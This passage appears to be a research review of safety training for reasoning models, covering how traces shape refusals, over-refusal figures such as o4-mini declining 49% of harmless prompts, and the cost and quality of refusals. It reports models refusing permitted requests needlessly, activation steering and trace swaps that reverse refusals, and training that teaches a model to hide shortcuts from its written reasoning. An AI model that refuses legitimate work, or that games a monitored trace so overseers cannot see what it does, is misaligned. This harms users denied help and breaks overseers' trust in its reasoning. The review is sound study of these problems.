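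Fixing the trace made the answers to a prompt more consistent, which wouldn't happen if the prompt alone settled the outcome. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 for the R1-distilled 8B model and from 0.045 to 0.003 for gpt-oss-20b. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers calculated it. Suppose only one of the 25 answers to a prompt complies. The standard deviation over all 25 is then 0.196, while the standard deviation within each trace averages 0.08 across the five traces, even if the trace had no influence. This could explain much of the smaller drop for Qwen3-8B, from 0.105 to 0.065, but not the near-total drop for gpt-oss-20b.

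Individual prompts give clearer evidence. When asked how to commit identity theft, the R1-distilled 8B model refused every time after three of its five traces and complied every time after the other two. To find where in a trace the outcome was settled, the researchers took 32 such prompts for this model and 32 for gpt-oss-20b. They gave each model the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time let it write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. The outcome often became consistent after a single sentence for the R1-distilled model, but more gradually for gpt-oss-20b.

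Small changes to the first sentence of the reasoning could reverse the R1-distilled model's answer. When the trace began with a statement that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts. When it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the average score was 0.98, close to full compliance. The same openings had similar effects on the R1-distilled 7B model. In most of the published examples, the model refused when the opening described the request as coming from another person and complied when the opening framed it as the model's own task.

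This suggests an easy way to improve almost any training target that includes reasoning, which is to start the trace by describing what the user wants, before any work on the task. R1-Act already begins by restating the request. The finding also helps explain how SafePath's eight-token opening could have such a large effect.

### Steering with and without the trace

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, changed the internal activity of the R1-distilled 8B model as well as its trace. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. To steer it towards compliance, they calculated the average difference in activity between refused harmful prompts and harmless ones, then subtracted it while the model was running.

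| Steering | Trace | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| On | Original trace, fixed | 39% |
| On | None | 70% |
| On | New trace, written under steering | 94% |
| Off | The trace written under steering | 48% |

Steering worked much better without the original trace, which suggests that the trace had contributed to the refusals. It worked best when the model could write a new trace under steering. In the last row, replacing the trace without any steering reversed 48 of the 100 refusals, which is the most direct evidence that the text itself matters.

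Yang and colleagues tested only one model, and they don't report how often it complied with no trace and no steering. That rate would probably have been low, since R1-distilled models are usually safer with an empty trace. They also used only requests that the model refused, so every original trace came before a refusal. A trace that leads towards compliance could be just as hard to overcome, which is another reason to train on traces that reject excuses firmly.

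### Whether the findings conflict

The two sets of results mostly answer different questions. Let $z$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $r$ be the trace it writes for a prompt $x$. The variation in the outcome has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x,r)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_r\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,r]\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is the variation that remains once the trace is fixed, and the second is the variation between traces. Ri and colleagues found that little variation remains after a fifth of the trace, which would be true if either the prompt or the first few sentences of the trace decided the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a lot of variation between traces for some prompts.

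The studies also used different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, including many on which the model always does the same thing. For their sentence-by-sentence test, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which different traces led to different answers, so the test can't show how often this happens. It is probably rare for gpt-oss-20b, whose scores on most prompts varied little from one answer to the next.

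The models also differ. The steering experiments and the tests of a single opening sentence both used R1-distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to imitate the form of their teacher's deliberation without gaining all of its function. Much of the evidence on refusal targets may therefore not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

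The results make sense if reading the prompt gives the model an initial leaning towards complying or refusing, the opening of the trace usually follows that leaning, and the rest of the trace and the answer follow the opening. Steering changes the leaning, which changes the trace and, through it, the answer. On borderline prompts, where the leaning is weak, chance differences in the opening can decide the outcome. A good training target therefore has to teach the model to recognise harm in the prompt and to start the trace well, because several hundred more tokens of analysis are unlikely to correct a bad start.

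### What reasoned targets change inside a model

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined whether the training target changes the internals of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on plain answers and refusals, and another on the same kind of data with reasoning from GPT-4o before each answer or refusal. Both versions used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 harmful prompts. They trained a third version on pairs of safe and unsafe answers using preference training, which makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

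The table gives harmful compliance on StrongREJECT questions, plain and disguised, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Plain | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
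| Reasoned | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preference | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoned targets did better than plain ones on both measures in all three models, which is stronger support for reasoning than anything in Ri and colleagues' retest. The advantage mostly disappeared on WildJailbreak's harder disguises, where Llama complied with 47.8% of prompts after plain training and 45.3% after reasoned training. Preference training reduced the rate to 21.8%. A developer mainly worried about jailbreaks may therefore gain more by changing the training method than by adding a reasoning trace.

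The over-refusal figures may be unreliable because Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". When Yang and colleagues tried a similar method on 50 answers from the R1-distilled 8B model, it caught only 36% of the refusals. If reasoned training also makes refusals less formulaic, some of the apparent drop in over-refusal isn't real. The preference data also differed from the rest, and Qwen3-8B had its thinking mode on only for the reasoned version. Reasoned training may also have made Gemma worse at general knowledge. In the steering tests, it answered 40% to 44% of 200 questions correctly after reasoned training, compared with 53% to 55% after plain training.

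The researchers calculated a refusal direction at each layer, which is the average difference in the model's internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after plain and preference training were more like each other than like the direction after reasoned training. In Llama and Qwen3, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after plain or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after reasoned training.

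The researchers also swapped activity between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affect refusal. In Llama, the most important component after plain training was an attention head, which moves information between words, and it worked against refusal. After reasoned training, the most important was a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's representation separately, and it promoted refusal. This shift isn't general, because feed-forward layers dominated in Qwen3 regardless of training. The measurements are somewhat unstable. When they ran one trained Gemma model twice, it changed its answer to 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

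These results suggest that training a model on reasoned targets can change how it handles a request as well as the text it writes first. If so, some of the benefit could remain even when the written trace has little influence on the answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so by switching off the trace after training.

### When reasoning models refuse better

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (anonymous, 2026) compared 18 finished models, including five pairs of a reasoning model and a chat model from the same family. In each of three runs, the models received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench. The score is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, the same gap as before but on a scale from −1 to 1.

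| Reasoning model | Score | Chat model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.74 | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 0.43 | Qwen3 235B, instruct | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.83 | −0.36 |

Of the reasoning models, only DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its chat counterpart. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, but also 49% of the harmless ones. The Qwen3 pair is the best comparison because both versions share a base model. Thinking made that model worse on both harmful and harmless prompts.

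The researchers sorted 2,844 traces by type. Deliberative traces, which present the decision as difficult, led to the right choice on 81% of harmful and 81% of harmless prompts. Traces that present the decision as obvious led to the right choice on 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. The two types differ mainly in which mistakes they make. Subtracting the rate of needless refusals from the rate of correct ones gives 0.62 for the deliberative traces and 0.58 for the others, though the researchers take the results as a sign that deliberation helps. Qwen3's thinking version wrote deliberative traces 85% of the time and had the lowest score of all.

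The paper also compared DeepSeek-R1 with the R1-distilled 32B model. R1 refused 85% of harmful prompts and the distilled model 65%, although the distilled model's traces were longer. Both refused 8% of the harmless prompts. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* attributes R1's advantage to reinforcement learning, which included a reward for harmless responses. But R1 is about 20 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. The result is another sign that copying a strong model's traces transfers its style more reliably than its judgement, but it doesn't show that imitation fails when the traces are written to teach safety.

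In a final test, the researchers told seven reasoning models to answer without reasoning. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so. The score fell by 0.23 for o4-mini and by 0.02 for Gemini, which the researchers interpret as a sign that o4-mini depends on its reasoning trace. However, the scores of the five models that kept reasoning also fell, by an average of 0.20. The instruction itself probably made the models less careful, so o4-mini's lower score is weak evidence that it depends on its trace.

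### Whether trained traces remain good evidence

Training a model on the wording of its traces could make them less useful for finding out what the model is doing. A model that has learned to write "this is fraud, so I should refuse" may write it regardless of what leads to its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoned refusals doesn't create a similar pressure to hide anything, because it only teaches the model to imitate examples in which the trace and the answer agree. RAPO is closer to Google's case because it scores the safety analysis in the trace during reinforcement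 learning. A model could learn to write analysis that scores well without using it, and the before-and-after test for changes of stance would be one way to check.

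## What do the targets cost in length and delay, and how good are the refusals?

If the opening of a trace mostly determines the answer, a developer needs another reason to train the model to write several hundred more tokens. Long traces add little to the compute needed for training. They can add much more when the model is in use, mainly if it also writes them for harmless requests. A long trace also doesn't guarantee a better-worded refusal, because good wording seems to depend on how the developer trains the answer itself.

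### The cost of training

Huang and colleagues timed both of their training runs on s1.1-32B, using eight H200 graphics processors. Five passes through 1,000 fixed-thought refusals took ten minutes. Five passes through 1,000 of SafeChain's long traces took 1.47 times as long, just under 15 minutes, but used only about 4% more memory (430 gigabytes against 414).

Memory use hardly changes because most of the memory holds the model's weights and the optimiser's records for each weight, which take up the same space whatever the training text is. A difference of five minutes on one machine is no reason to prefer either target.

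Generating the examples can take more compute than training on them. For STAR-1, DeepSeek-R1 answered 40,961 requests, and Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the responses. If each response had about 400 tokens, the teacher wrote 16 million tokens to produce a dataset of 400,000. A fixed thought takes no compute to generate. But the developer generates the dataset only once, while every trace the finished model writes takes additional compute.

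### The cost in use

In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, bare refusals averaged 17 tokens, short reasoning 155 and long safety reasoning 397, including the refusal. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait about 0.3, 3 and 8 seconds for the complete response. Faster hardware shortens all three waits in proportion.

Eight seconds matters little to someone who has asked for a phishing email. Most users ask for harmless things, though, and a habit of safety analysis could slow those answers too. Suppose a share $f$ of requests is harmful, and safety training adds $n_h$ tokens to the response to a harmful request and $n_b$ to the response to a harmless one. The average addition is

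$$\bar n = f\,n_h + (1-f)\,n_b.$$

How often a model writes a safety analysis for harmless requests can affect average response length more than how long the analysis is. If 1% of requests are harmful, a 400-token analysis written only for those requests adds an average of four tokens per response. A 150-token analysis before every answer adds 150 tokens, or three seconds. SafePath's eight-token primer would also add more tokens on average than the 400-token analysis if the model wrote it for every request.

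Safety Chain-of-Thought delays every answer by design, because its check comes first. If that check is about as long as Zhang and colleagues' checklist targets, the delay is roughly three seconds. SafePath adds less delay. On MATH-500, the trained 8B model's primers added fewer than two tokens per problem on average, although this count excludes any further safety reasoning the primer may have triggered.

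### What models write after training

The length of a training target does not reliably predict how much the trained model will write. SafePath and R1-Act, for example, both leave the model to write part of the response. Papers that compare refusal targets rarely report how many tokens their trained models generate, so the delays above are estimates from the training data.

Safety training may even save tokens on harmful requests, since a harmful plan takes more words than a refusal. Jiang and colleagues compared reasoning models' responses on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. Models without this training can also think at length before answering. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, it wrote about 900 words of thinking before it answered, much more than a 400-token refusal.

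The average token count over all prompts could be misleading because needless refusals are short, so a model that declines a third of harmless requests would look efficient. A fair measurement would report token counts for harmful and harmless requests separately, before and after training, and would include only the harmless requests that the model answered both times. It should also count the trace and the answer separately, because a user can read an answer as the model writes it but has to wait for a hidden trace to finish.

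### Changing the amount of thinking without training

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of thinking length more directly by controlling it in six R1-distilled models, without further training. ZeroThink forces an empty trace. LessThink replaces the trace with one fixed sentence, "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much." MoreThink prevents the model from ending its trace, and can insert "Wait" to extend it, until the model has tried to end it ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

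The table gives the share of safe responses. The first two columns average the six models, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

| Thinking | StrongREJECT, average | WildJailbreak, average | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildJailbreak, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 42% | 54% | 50% | 57% |
| ZeroThink | 99% | 96% | 89% | 99% |
| LessThink | 94% | 79% | 64% | 92% |
| MoreThink | 62% | 59% | 52% | 59% |

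Both less thinking and more thinking made the models safer than usual, but less thinking worked far better. At 50 tokens a second, LessThink's sentence takes about a third of a second to generate, while 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a trace relies on an instinct for safety, because it has no earlier reasoning that could lead it to an unsafe answer. The LessThink results support this, since its sentence doesn't mention safety and even assumes that the model will answer. That assumption may also explain why LessThink did worse than an empty trace on disguised prompts, especially with the smaller models. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that MoreThink helps by giving the model room to reconsider. If so, the reconsidering was unreliable. On 60 StrongREJECT prompts, with five responses to each, MoreThink raised the 7B model's share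 of safe responses from 35% to 45%. But the share of prompts with five safe responses stayed at 15%, compared with 97% under ZeroThink.

These tests don't show that developers should turn thinking off. They cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the models declined, and a reasoning model loses much of its skill when its trace is empty. The tests also varied only how long the models thought when answering, which is different from training a model on a shorter or longer safety analysis.

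### More thinking in a model trained to use it

OpenAI's models seem to benefit more from extra thinking. Guan and colleagues conclude from their work on deliberative alignment that reasoning lets a model behave more safely by using more computation when it answers a request. *On Deliberative Alignment* describes o1's improvement as modest when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. *Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reports initial evidence that more computation significantly improves robustness to several kinds of attack, while making models larger had hardly helped on its own.

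The logarithmic scale matters for cost. If safety follows

$$S(n) \approx a + b\log_2 n,$$

where $n$ is the number of thinking tokens, each doubling adds the same amount, $b$. Going from 200 tokens to 400 takes four more seconds at 50 tokens a second. The same gain again takes eight more seconds, and the next takes 16. A developer would want to spend that time only on requests that need it, such as those whose harm the model has to infer from a long text, where extra effort helped gpt-oss-120b most.

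The contrast with the R1-distilled models probably comes from training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason more effectively about the company's policies, while the distilled models learned to reason from examples, without this training. Extra tokens help more when a model uses them to examine the request than when it uses them to plan an answer or look for excuses to give one.

If users can see a model's written safety reasoning, it can also leak harmful information and show attackers how the model makes its decisions, as Wang, Tang and colleagues point out in *More Thinking, Less Talking*. They ask whether a model can keep the benefits of deliberation without writing out the reasoning, which would also remove the delay.

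### What makes a refusal good

Most of the experiments on refusal targets treat a refusal as a success if it contains nothing harmful. By that standard, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" is a perfect answer to the user who wants a phishing email. So is this one:

> I can't write this email, because it would trick people into handing over their bank details. If you're training staff to recognise scams, I can list the warning signs or help you plan a session.

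The longer refusal is better. It gives a reason specific to the request, offers safe help to someone who may have had an honest purpose, and avoids harmful detail. A refusal that explained which phrases make such emails convincing would be specific and perhaps helpful, but it would give the harmful detail that a refusal should withhold.

The decision to refuse also has to be right, and sometimes that is open to dispute. Huang and colleagues count the question about the Spanish swear word as harmful and criticise the model for answering it. But a translator or a language student might ask the same question. It would seem reasonable to answer it plainly and note that the word is vulgar, and refusing would be a mistake even if the refusal were courteous.

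The usual metrics, attack success rate and over-refusal rate, don't measure whether a refusal gives a clear reason or a useful alternative. The scores that Wang and colleagues used to select STAR-1's examples also don't cover whether a refusal would help the user.

### Long traces that end in a stock refusal

Careful reasoning can still lead to a bare refusal. In OpenAI's illustration of deliberative alignment, o1 decodes a request and works through the policy at length, then tells the user only, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

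OpenAI wanted this kind of answer, which it describes as following its "hard refusal style guidelines". The style keeps the model's analysis out of the answer the user sees. The example shows that a model can learn from written specifications how to phrase a refusal as well as when to refuse. OpenAI's announcement gives scores for jailbreaks and needless refusals but no figure for how often o1 follows the style guidelines.

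### Replacing refusals with safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different aim for its safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. They gave o3 two prompts asking for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt written in technical language. It refused the blunter one, and again its trace was about policy and its refusal was a single stock sentence.

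The problem is worst for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, describes someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess the person's purpose.

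Yuan and colleagues instead train the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The supervised stage works like deliberative alignment, with traces that consult the policy, but the targets use three kinds of answer. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and an alternative. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

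$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer complies with the policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes carrying out the task and also explaining a refusal or suggesting something safer. The reward models score the final answer, not the trace.

Some invented scores for the phishing request show how this works.

| Answer | Safety, $s$ | Helpfulness, $h$ | Reward |
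|---|---|---|---|
| A working phishing email | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A stock refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with a reason and an alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An overview of phishing with slightly too much detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

If the reward depended only on whether the model refused, the two refusals would score the same. Multiplying the scores favours the more useful refusal and still gives no reward to a seriously harmful answer. However, the last row shows that a small violation can raise the reward if it makes the answer useful enough, so the reward doesn't strictly enforce the policy.

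### Whether the answers improved

Yuan and colleagues trained two models in the style of o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe under the relevant policy, then graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A stock refusal scores 1, a warning or safety education 2, a concrete alternative or partial answer 3, and a full answer 4.

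Safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left its safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts and by less on the others. One point on that scale separates a stock refusal from one that explains the risk. The scale somewhat favours the new method, because OpenAI trained that model to offer what the grader rewards and the other model to refuse.

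Human reviewers provide a better check. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave a third fewer of its answers the lowest of four grades, clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. They also preferred the safe-completion answer when weighing helpfulness and safety together.

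The results also show some sign of the weakness in the reward. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious, since the unsafe answers as a group became less harmful. That may be a good trade-off for questions about car theft, but for weapons that could kill thousands of people, a developer may prefer a stock refusal that leaves no room for a partial leak. In a separate test of 620 prompts about biological risks, though, the two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

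GPT-5 beat o3 by wider margins on the same tests. Among the biology answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is newer and more capable, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the training's effect.

Better refusals take more words. GPT-5's answer to the technical version of the pyrotechnics question is about 160 words long. It declines to give the specifications, explains why, lists legitimate sources and offers two kinds of safe help. At 50 tokens a second, that takes four or five seconds to write, compared with a fraction of a second for a stock refusal. This is a better use of the time than a hidden trace of the same length, because the user can read the answer as it appears.

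### Rewarding the trace and the answer separately

Kim and Kumar (June 2026) also score the answer separately, but for a different purpose. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, they argue that models refuse too much because their reasoning rarely explores a harmful reading of the request and then returns to a safe answer. They tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Most traces stayed harmless throughout, and when a trace became harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too.

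Their method, SEAR, rewards a 1.5-billion-parameter model for harmful reasoning and for a safe answer in the same response. If $z$ is the trace and $y$ is the answer, each token $k$ of the response to a harmful prompt receives

$$r_k = \begin{cases} \min\bigl(M(z),\,0.3\bigr) & \text{if } k \text{ is in the trace,} \\ 1 - M(y) & \text{if } k \text{ is in the answer,} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the highest harmfulness score that a moderation model gives to the text. The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive to make the reasoning as harmful as possible. On harmless prompts, the model receives an ordinary reward for being helpful.

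Kim and Kumar had to keep the two rewards separate. When they applied the sum of the rewards to the whole response, the answers quickly became safe, but the traces kept becoming more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. When they stopped training on responses whose answers were already safe, the traces became less harmful, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

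SEAR's score for combining safety with compliance was 0.930. A version with a reward only for the answer scored 0.892, and one with the summed rewards scored 0.910. The score is the quadratic mean of $d$, the share of PAIR and GCG attacks that the model resisted, and $c$, the share of borderline harmless prompts that it didn't refuse:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}.$$

This formula slightly favours uneven results. A model with 100% on one measure and 80% on the other gets 0.906, while one with 90% on both gets 0.900. A model that refuses everything still gets 0.707. The comparison suggests that SEAR improved the tradeoff, but the two rates are more informative than the combined score.

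The method doesn't train the model to write better refusals. A stock refusal contains nothing harmful, so it earns the full reward for the answer, and adding a reason or alternative can't increase that reward. In Kim and Kumar's example, the model starts to plan blackmail step by step in its trace, stops, and answers "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." On harmless prompts, the test measures whether the model refused, not how useful its answer was. Kim and Kumar's main results also leave out response lengths, but a trace that explores a harmful plan before rejecting it is unlikely to be the shortest way to refuse, and it would be risky to show to users.

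### Whether a longer trace gives a better refusal

The examples from o1, o3 and SEAR show that a long trace can end in a bare refusal. The controlled experiment on safe completions is stronger evidence that reasoning first isn't enough to produce a good refusal, because both models reasoned before answering and the one rewarded for useful answers in training gave better answers. A developer who wants good refusals therefore has to put them in the training targets or reward them directly.

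The trace can still help if the model uses it to plan the answer. Before declining the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 used its trace to identify what it had to leave out and planned to point the user to published safety standards. Its answer followed that plan. Yuan and colleagues' supervised examples teach this kind of planning, so their experiment changed both what the traces contained and how training scored the answers. The experiment doesn't show how much planning is necessary. A model can decide in one sentence to explain the warning signs of phishing instead of writing the email, and a specific reason can be even shorter, as in the rationale-only answers that worked well for chat models.

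A model trained on a fixed refusal gets no practice at writing a better one, even if a long reasoning trace comes before it. A direct test would pair short and long traces with stock and specific refusals, and use the same requests for all four targets. Reviewers who couldn't see the traces would judge each answer's decision to help or refuse, the reason it gives, the alternative it offers and any harmful detail. Researchers would also record the lengths of the traces and answers for both harmful and harmless requests.
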